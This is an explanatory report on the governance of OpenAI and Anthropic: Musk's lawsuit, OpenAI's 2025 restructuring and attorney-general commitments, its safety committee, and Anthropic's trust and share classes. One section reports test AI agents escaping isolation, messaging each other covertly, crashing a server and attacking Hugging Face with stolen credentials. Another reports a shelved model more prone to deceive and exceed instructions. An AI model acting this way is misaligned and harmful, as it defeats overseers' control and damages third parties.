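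Withheld information seems to have led to Altman's dismissal, but the directors had evidence when they acted. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo with supporting screenshots beforehand. The board accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave employees no examples. Sharing some of the evidence might have helped the directors argue their case, but it would not have given them another supplier of computing or a way to keep the staff.

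The company's complex structure contributed least to the outcome. The dismissal took effect immediately through every layer of the company, and nobody had to search the contracts to find out who was in charge. A simpler structure with the same disclosure rules would not have prevented the outcome. According to the chapter, a public benefit corporation would probably not have done better, but nonprofit control probably made matters worse by keeping the directors distant from the employees and Microsoft, so that they misjudged how both would react.

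### What Musk's lawsuit uncovered

WilmerHale's evidence stayed private, but a lawsuit by Elon Musk made a lot of other evidence public. Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He resigned from the board in February 2018 and sued in August 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a profit-making business with Microsoft's help. OpenAI called the case "baseless", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI noted elsewhere that Musk had become a competitor.

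The two sides had to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, describes what came out:

- In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"
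- After setting up the for-profit company in 2019, OpenAI moved all of the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. A witness testified to this on OpenAI's behalf.
- The same witness put the company's profit cap at "north of $250 billion", which had to be paid out before the nonprofit received any of the excess.
- Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion, $12 billion on the next $2 billion, and $60 billion on the $10 billion it committed in 2023. The last limit would rise by 20% a year from January 2025, the increase that The Economist had reported.
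- In February 2022 Altman shared a plan with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk".

Private benefit means that a charity's work serves private parties too much. The tax authority challenged St. David's hospital in Texas over the same concern. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's formal control, and Microsoft had heard about it 21 months before the board dismissed Altman. The ruling's account of the plan does not show whether the outside directors had also heard about it. If they had not, Altman withheld information from them that mattered far more to their role than a product's launch date.

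The ruling also quotes private notes that Brockman made in November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed, and that if they became a benefit corporation three months later "then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could infer from the notes that Brockman meant to deceive Musk. At that stage she had to interpret the evidence in Musk's favour, so she was not finding that Brockman did.

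### Who could sue, and when

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the judge to reject the main claim without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). It argued that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. In most states, a donor would struggle to establish standing.

Gonzalez Rogers relied on California cases going back to 1964, which allow people with a special interest in a charitable trust to sue alongside the attorney general. She held that donors who give for a specific purpose have such an interest. OpenAI objected that Musk had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring organisation. The sponsor owns the money once the donor pays it in, and the donor can only advise on where to send it. The judge replied that the sponsors had followed Musk's advice, and that OpenAI's rule would leave many charitable gifts without a donor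 who could enforce their terms. She left it to the trial to decide whether Musk had made his gifts on condition that OpenAI stay open-source and nonprofit.

The result might have been different in Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated. Delaware does not let donors sue to enforce the duties of a charity's directors, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Many of the documents about OpenAI's governance became public because a wealthy donor sued in a court that applied California's more permissive rule.

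Musk brought 26 claims in November 2024. Just before the trial he dropped the fraud claims, leaving two against OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported. These were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit one ought to give back. A related claim accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Musk wanted up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an order making OpenAI a nonprofit research organisation again.

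The jury heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, it found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The claim against Microsoft failed as well, because it depended on the claim about the trust.

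Musk had argued that OpenAI changed gradually and that its "bare bones" announcements hid how far it had gone. The January ruling found no evidence that Altman had told him the specifics of the profit cap or the extent of the asset transfer. But Musk had received the term sheet and the draft announcement by March 2019. The jury did not explain which facts should have alerted him, but its verdict suggests a risk for anyone who relies on partial disclosure. A general announcement may start the time limit for suing while the terms that would show whether to sue are still in private contracts.

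Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). His lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask the judge to let the appeal go ahead before she dealt with the rest of the case. MLex (2026) reported that in July 2026 she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate Musk's antitrust claims and everything else without a final judgment. Later that month, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims, although the judge had been sceptical of them.

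## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and its agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI removed its profit cap as part of a larger reorganisation, which it completed on October 28, 2025. The company's first plan would have given the nonprofit money and taken away its control of the business. Two attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge and obtained 20 written commitments. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI has kept a few of these, but the public depends on the attorneys general to check most of them.

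### From no control to partial control

According to Transformer, news broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit's board. Jennings opened a review on October 9. OpenAI published its plan that December, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes the main passage. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have been an ordinary minority shareholder, so the attorneys general would also have lost nearly all their oversight of the business.

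On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. Not For Private Gain objected that month that this control could be much weaker than before. Since 2019 the nonprofit had managed the business under an operating agreement that put the mission first. Under the new plan it would instead choose the company's directors, who would have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's charter gave them one.

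In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board. They said its charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this. Obsolete, which quotes the letter, also describes pressure from OpenAI. Its executives had told The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it didn't get its way, although Altman said he had assured Bonta that it would not threaten to leave. The first commitment in the agreement with California is to keep both headquarters there.

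After Altman's return in 2023, the nonprofit law scholars Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz considered how a new board might free OpenAI's business from its charitable purposes. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a summary of their 2024 article on board control, describes two options, dissolving the charity or rewriting its purposes. Either step would typically require notice to regulators, and the existing assets would have to stay charitable. OpenAI did neither. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept its mission but changed what it owned and how much of the business it managed. Blue Cross of California had also kept its charity in existence, and its first regulator concluded that it owed nothing. But Bonta and Jennings treated OpenAI's change as an exchange that had to be fair to the nonprofit.

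### The stake and the warrant

The Foundation received 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Microsoft also gained the right to use OpenAI's models through 2032, including any artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Transformer reports. Under the old terms, its access to OpenAI's technology would have ended once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. In return for the new terms, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). The nonprofit no longer has the right it once reserved to govern AGI.

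The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times its 2025 level after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. Suppose the shares start at $100 and the warrant lets the Foundation buy at $1,000. The right to buy one share would be worth $500, or a third of a share, if the price were $1,500 in 2040, but nothing if the price were $950. OpenAI says the Foundation receives more equity the further the price exceeds the target, but it has not published the number of shares the warrant covers.

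Not For Private Gain warns that this design gives the charity a reason to want very fast growth, even though the charity may have to slow the company down for safety. The same people decide whether to pursue that growth and whether to slow down.

New investors have since reduced the Foundation's percentage stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought newly issued shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). In December 2026 the stake was worth $167 billion, which made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

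### Whether the Foundation was fairly paid

Financially, the Foundation mainly gave up its claim to all profit above the caps. Its own stake in the old company was small, about 2% according to reporting from 2023. The table gives a rough calculation of when the exchange was a good one. OpenAI's witness in Musk's lawsuit put the total of the caps at more than $250 billion. The true total may have been much higher, partly because of the 20% yearly increases, so the table also includes a total of $1 trillion. The calculation leaves out the nonprofit's small stake, the warrant, dilution and the timing of payments.

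| Profit paid out over OpenAI's life | Nonprofit's part, if caps total $250 billion | Nonprofit's part, if caps total $1 trillion | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | nothing | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new terms are better for the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well, but worse if it does extremely well. The old and new terms break even at lifetime payouts of about $338 billion if the caps total $250 billion, and at about $1.35 trillion if they total $1 trillion. The warrant narrows the gap in the bottom row. According to Obsolete, a person involved in the talks told The Information that the Foundation might receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a $5 trillion valuation.

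The Foundation gave up most in the case for which OpenAI created the caps, where AGI made one company enormously rich, though an ordinary charity might sensibly prefer a solid 26% to a distant claim that could pay nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks a fair price would have been over half of the company, according to Transformer. At the 2025 valuation of roughly $500 billion, that puts the shortfall above $120 billion. Mowshowitz's argument includes 20% to 40% of the company for control alone, which looks too high because the Foundation kept the right to appoint the directors, though the right it gave up to manage the business did have some value.

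Delaware and California checked the price differently. Jennings hired a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and independent lawyers, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The announcement does not give Moelis's valuation. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta's office relies on OpenAI's own representation that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no important facts, so an omission could reopen the question. OpenAI's directors also took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously, but nearly all of them would sit on the boards of both parties to the deal.

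EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits, had asked for OpenAI's charitable assets to be moved to an independent organisation, citing the case of Blue Cross of California. Judith Bell, who campaigned over Blue Cross in the 1990s and now works at the San Francisco Foundation, said of the OpenAI deal, "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here" (Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)). A separate foundation would at least have bargained with the company at arm's length, but it would have had no say over which models OpenAI releases unless the attorneys general had secured one in some other way.

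The public also benefits only as fast as the Foundation spends. The 5% spending rule for private foundations would require $9.5 billion a year on assets of $190 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that the rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is legally a public charity. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies as a public charity. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

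### The terms, and who can check them

The agreements with California and Delaware are nearly identical. Five of their terms matter most for oversight.

Only the Foundation holds Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's board can also remove directors, but the company's charter lets shareholders remove up to a third of them in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation would still choose the replacements. When the Foundation held 26%, reaching two-thirds without it would have required about 90% of the other shares. At 22.3%, the figure is about 86%, and it will keep falling as OpenAI issues more shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that vote on directors. All these rights last only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and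 its board may give them up.

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. On everything else they balance the two, as in any PBC. The memorandum counts everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides as safety and security but does not otherwise define the phrase, and OpenAI has not published its own interpretation. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. Even when a decision clearly concerns safety and security, a director who wants to launch early for the money can usually justify it by the mission, for example by arguing that the public would get a useful tool sooner.

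The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the company. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. A resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the company define the committee's powers. The public has seen only a few quoted passages of the resolution and none of the contract.

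The two boards had to become slightly more separate. Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Directors who serve on both boards must take a yearly course on their duties to each, taught by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

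The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a significant cut in the Foundation's Class N rights. In California the period does not start until the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives the states time to go to court but does not give them a veto. Three weeks is short compared with the review of CareFirst's sale, which took Maryland more than a year. Senior company managers must also be available to meet the attorneys general every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year.

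| Term | Who can check compliance | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Class N rights | The Foundation's board, shareholders and the attorneys general | The charter and the names of the directors |
| Only the mission counts on safety | The attorneys general, if they obtain records of the directors' reasons | The rule, but not the reasons |
| Power to halt a release | The committee, and the attorneys general, who are entitled to the contract | A summary of the power, but not the contract or a record of its use |
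| Separation of the boards | Anyone, for membership; the company's board, for independence | Who sits on which board |
| Notice and meetings | The attorneys general | The duty to give notice, but nothing about the meetings |

The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. By September 2026, shortly before the first was due, it had not published one.

OpenAI's share structure is simpler than it was. The individually negotiated caps are gone, and the main rules about control are in the charter, which is public. But the public can fully check only who sits on which board, because the contracts behind the other promises are private and phrases such as "safety and security" are vague. Simplifying the shares further would not make those promises easier to check.

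### A model that passes the company's own test

A hypothetical case shows how the terms work together. OpenAI has trained a model that is good at planning laboratory experiments. Its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether new models cross the company's danger thresholds and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group finds that this model falls just below the threshold for help with biological weapons and recommends release. The chief executive agrees and sets a release date two weeks away.

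Suppose Kolter, who receives the company's board papers, notices that testers spent only three days trying to get dangerous instructions out of a new model. The committee asks for more data, and that request alone may delay the launch. When the data arrives, two members still have doubts and persuade the others to halt the release for a month of further tests. The delay may cost OpenAI a great deal of money because a competitor is about to launch a similar model, but the committee has to ignore that loss.

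The contract should require the company to wait. If the managers released the model anyway, the Foundation could go to court or replace the company's directors. By late 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. A majority is six votes, so at least four of those nine would have to vote against a board they sat on.

The Foundation's board could also side with the managers. It gave the committee its powers and could presumably narrow them after notifying the attorney general. It could replace the chair, as long as the new chair did not sit on the company's board, and the California memorandum does not require notice of that change.

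The agreements do not require OpenAI to tell the attorneys general about the halt when it happens, though they might hear of it at the next quarterly meeting. The public would see only that OpenAI had not released a model. The company's published release procedure, the Preparedness Framework, would not help much either. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, and it did not reflect the committee's power to stop a release, according to Not For Private Gain.

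### Stronger oversight or only a formality

Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring but called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan. Although it did not consider the result better than OpenAI's previous structure, in which the nonprofit managed everything, it saw one possible gain in oversight. The attorneys general could always investigate the nonprofit, but they had no regular contact with it and few specific promises to enforce. They now have scheduled meetings and a list of terms, and OpenAI has agreed that a San Francisco court will settle disputes with California.

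The directors' legal duties also give the states some leverage. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the overlap between the boards matters less because the Foundation's directors have a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce. Aprill and her co-authors had earlier written that even the most careful structure is "for naught" unless directors fulfil this duty. They also doubted that regulators with depleted budgets could provide effective oversight.

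Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the restructuring "impermissible" because it subordinated the nonprofit to the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had already argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, despite the nonprofit's formal control. On this view, a right to dismiss directors provides little oversight if the directors themselves hold it. Critics quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy contrast OpenAI with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has a fully independent board.

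The overlap could also let the Class N shares entrench managers instead of serving the mission. Not For Private Gain observes that if most Foundation directors were loyal mainly to the company, the shares would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defence against a takeover by Musk.

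Many of those directors have business ties to OpenAI or its market. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten in office at the start of September 2026. Taylor, for one, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California. Musk's lawsuit revealed that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Such a tie does not prove that a director acted badly, but readers of the agreement would probably not expect so many "independent" directors to have one.

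Taylor's testimony in that lawsuit supports the sceptics. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, Taylor replied that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The agreements give the nonprofit a much larger role. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help the part-time directors on the Safety and Security Committee, although the company must supply the resources the nonprofit reasonably needs.

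### How the Foundation used its powers in 2026

Kolter testified at the Musk trial on May 12, 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and had delayed others by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. This is the best evidence that the Foundation's control is real, and it became public because Musk, a former donor, had sued. The testimony does not establish which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether anything changed as a result.

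A more difficult test came that summer. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The account by Not For Private Gain shows how many chances OpenAI had to intervene:

- In May, agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages on an improvised board. Staff noticed but did not understand what it meant.
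- On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a security test but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.
- About 700 agents then took part in the attack, in which they stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI did not realise for a week that its own agents were responsible, and only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

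The committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee also has authority over how the company develops models, so it could have demanded safer tests, but only if somebody had told it about the earlier incidents. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone did. Kolter is entitled to whatever safety information the company shares with its board, so if managers share nothing, he receives nothing. Toner had complained of the same weakness under the old structure. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, and California's attorney general has opened another, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

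The Foundation's board also changed. Larry Summers, who was a director when the restructuring closed, had left by September. In July, the bank executives David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both companies are OpenAI customers. On September 9, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board. His appointment met the requirement for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline.

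Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Christiano neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The appointment added an expert who is unlikely to approve models without scrutiny, but it did little to change the balance of votes on the full board.

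Later that month OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests and was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described the decision as "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. Public evidence indicates that the company made the decision, but it is unclear whether the committee demanded it, approved it or merely heard about it. Because the model failed the company's own tests, the decision shows little about what happens when managers want to release a model and the committee does not.

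OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. On the day the restructuring closed, Altman called a stock-market listing "the most likely path", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In June 2026 the company announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission but had not decided when to list, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026). In August OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

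A stock market listing would bring in shareholders who want profit, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing. OpenAI would also have to publish its registration statement, which would probably need to include the terms of the Foundation's warrant.

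## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its five share classes

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a public registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a step OpenAI is preparing to take. The exhibits included an agreement among Anthropic's founders and the agreement that governs its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the company's directors. Anthropic had described the Trust in public since 2023 but had kept the trust agreement private. The filing therefore provides a test of how much disclosure helps, but only a rough one, because the company introduced new voting shares for its founders and employees at the same time.

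### What outsiders knew before the filing

Anthropic created the Trust because being a public benefit corporation (PBC) does not by itself make a company's directors answer to the public. Anthropic wanted its directors to have "the requisite accountability and incentives" when their decisions would have effects far beyond the company. The Trust has five trustees with no financial stake, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic says the trustees consult the company before choosing a successor.

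The Trust gained its power in stages. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the Trust would first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. The board later grew to seven. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that the Trust's appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

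That majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, who held another of the Trust's seats, resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty on October 7. The vacancy left the Trust's appointees with three of the six filled seats. Under the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, he could have decided any vote that divided the Trust's directors from the others. Board votes are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether he did. The trustees could presumably have prevented such ties by filling the seat.

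The charter was the best source outsiders had. Delaware keeps companies' charters on file, but someone has to request them. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, did so and put the copies in an online folder, which Willison (2026) found using Anthropic's model, Claude. In the 2021 version, Anthropic's mission was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", but later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. Both phrases leave the directors a lot of discretion.

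Reading the charter still involved guesswork, and loops had to work out by elimination that the Trust had appointed one director, Chris Liddell. The charter also used terms defined in a private voting agreement, to which the Trust seemed to be a party. Outsiders could not rule out that this agreement obliged the trustees to elect particular people.

Earlier versions of the charter, according to loops, required certain decisions to be approved by either 61% of the directors or one particular director, whom investors elected. A private agreement listed those decisions. On a board of five, the Trust's planned majority of three would have been 60%, just short of the threshold. On a board of seven, its four directors are 57%. Investors in startups often ask for a veto over matters such as new debt, so the clause may have been routine. But someone who had read only that the Trust would elect a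 majority of the board would not have known that this majority could not approve some decisions on its own.

### Twenty-four days to read the documents

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* relayed a report that the founders would get extra votes, but the terms were unknown. By late October, the company was presenting itself to stock-market investors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, pointed out that these investors still could not read the Trust's rules. Anthropic filed publicly four days later.

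The registration took effect on November 18, when Anthropic set the price at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), and trading was due to start the next day. Investors therefore had 24 days between the filing and the start of trading, while the SEC's staff had had a draft for more than four months. The sale closed on November 20 with 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion at that price.

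Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counted 33 exhibits in addition to a prospectus of more than 330 pages. The exhibits include five charter and bylaw documents, the investors' rights agreement, five financing agreements and 14 other contracts. The trust and founder agreements come last, as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Rijo lists a stockholders' agreement but no document called a voting agreement. A private company's voting agreement usually ends when the company lists its shares.

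| What an overseer might ask | Before October 26, 2026 | After the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects each director? | Partly a matter of inference from the charter | In the prospectus |
| What rules bind the trustees? | Summaries by the company and its lawyers | Exhibit 99.1 |
| How do the founders vote together? | Press reports of a plan | Exhibit 99.2 |
| What rights do early investors have? | Private | In the investors' rights agreement |
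| What revenue must Anthropic earn to unlock Google's money? | Private | Blacked out |

### Who holds each class

An ordinary share combines a claim on profits with a vote. Anthropic separates the two. Three of its five share classes have votes but no claim on profits, and another has a claim on profits but almost no votes. The table draws on the prospectus, Lichtenberg, and Rijo.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits | When it ends |
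|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, with a combined limit of 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | No end date |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None | After fewer than three co-founders have belonged to Founder LLC for 90 days |
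| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Elects a majority of the board | None | No end date |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None | An employee who joins a competitor loses it |

The general vote covers shareholders' proposals and the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the founders' 50.1% to the Trust's power, because they apply to separate votes on separate questions. The founders can decide most shareholder resolutions, on which the Trust has no say. The Trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the board supervises the managers and can replace the chief executive.

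According to Popular AI, the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy, so they influence the company through the directors they pick and the advice they give.

### What a 10% shareholder can do

A pension fund that owned 10% of the Class A shares would have 4.99% of the general vote, because Class A as a whole has 49.9%. The fund would have no vote in the election of the Trust's four directors.

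The fund now proposes that Anthropic publish the board's reasons whenever the board approves a powerful new model. Every Class A shareholder except the founders supports the proposal. Even if the founders' Class A shares were also voted for it, it would get 49.9% of the vote and fail. The company was worth roughly $1.4 trillion at the offering price, so the fund may have paid $100 billion or more for its shares.

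The seven founders hold about 55% of the general vote, not just 50.1%, because they also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together, those 1.7 billion or so shares make up around 10% of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg reports that a co-founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general vote.

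An advantage of this arrangement is that founders could give away their shares without losing control. But their control would no longer depend on having much money at stake, which would weaken the usual argument for founder control, that founders lose most if the company does badly.

### When the founders disagree

Founder LLC's initial members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to use the Class F share. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes.

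If Class A splits 60 to 40 on a proposal, the Class F votes split the same way, and so does the overall vote. The Class F share therefore doesn't change the result, and the pension fund's 10% of Class A counts for 10% of the general vote. A deadlock thus gives the decision to ordinary shareholders, who may care more about profit than the founders do, and gives the trustees no additional say.

Deadlock is unlikely at first, because seven people voting yes or no will produce a majority unless someone abstains. It becomes more likely once a founder leaves, since the remaining six can split three to three. If only three remain, two of them can cast the controlling vote of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

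When the Class F share ends, the public gets the general vote, but the board also becomes harder to replace. Its directors will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Only about a third of the seats come up for election each year, so neither a hostile buyer nor shareholders with good reasons to want a new board could replace all the directors at one meeting. The Trust keeps its power to elect most of the directors because the Class T share has no end date.

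### Removing a director who has broken no rule

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, treats a company as "controlled" if one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Reuters attributes Anthropic's controlled status to the Trust's power over the board. A controlled company does not need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on that committee. Anthropic set up the Trust as an independent check, but the Trust's power has allowed a senior manager onto the committee that normally looks for new directors.

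The trustees might want to replace a director they elected because they think the director accepts the managers' safety reports too readily. If the director has done nothing wrong, lawyers call this removal without cause.

Under Delaware's default rule, if one class of shares elects a director, only that class votes on removing the director without cause. The Trust holds the only Class T share, so it could remove a director elected by Class T on its own, and Founder LLC could not block the removal.

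A charter can change that default, however. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus describes the Trust as "generally" having the authority to remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions, and it refers readers to later sections and the charter for the details. Two possible conditions would make a large difference:

- If removal needed the nominating committee's support, Daniela Amodei would help decide the fate of a director whose job is to supervise her.
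- If it needed the employees' approval through their Class E shares, the decision would pass to people who work for the managers. Many of them would also have money at stake, as OpenAI's employees did when they forced Altman's return.

The trustees would then need to elect a replacement. They could find their own candidate, but trustees with other careers may find it easier to take a name from the committee's list. In that case, Daniela Amodei could influence the choice without formal power over the Trust's vote.

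The staggered board also complicates the removal of directors. Delaware law normally lets shareholders remove directors without cause, but if the board is staggered, they need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. An overseer who learned the removal rule while the founders were in control would therefore have to check it again after they left. Even if all the relevant documents are public, a lawyer may need some time to work out which rule applies.

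### Who can change or end the Trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees, as "a kind of failsafe" against them. The required supermajority would rise over time, because commitment to the mission would matter more as the technology became more powerful.

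loops found another route in the pre-listing charter. The Class T share could become ordinary common stock, but this needed the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. It would not help anyone who wanted to overcome the trustees' opposition.

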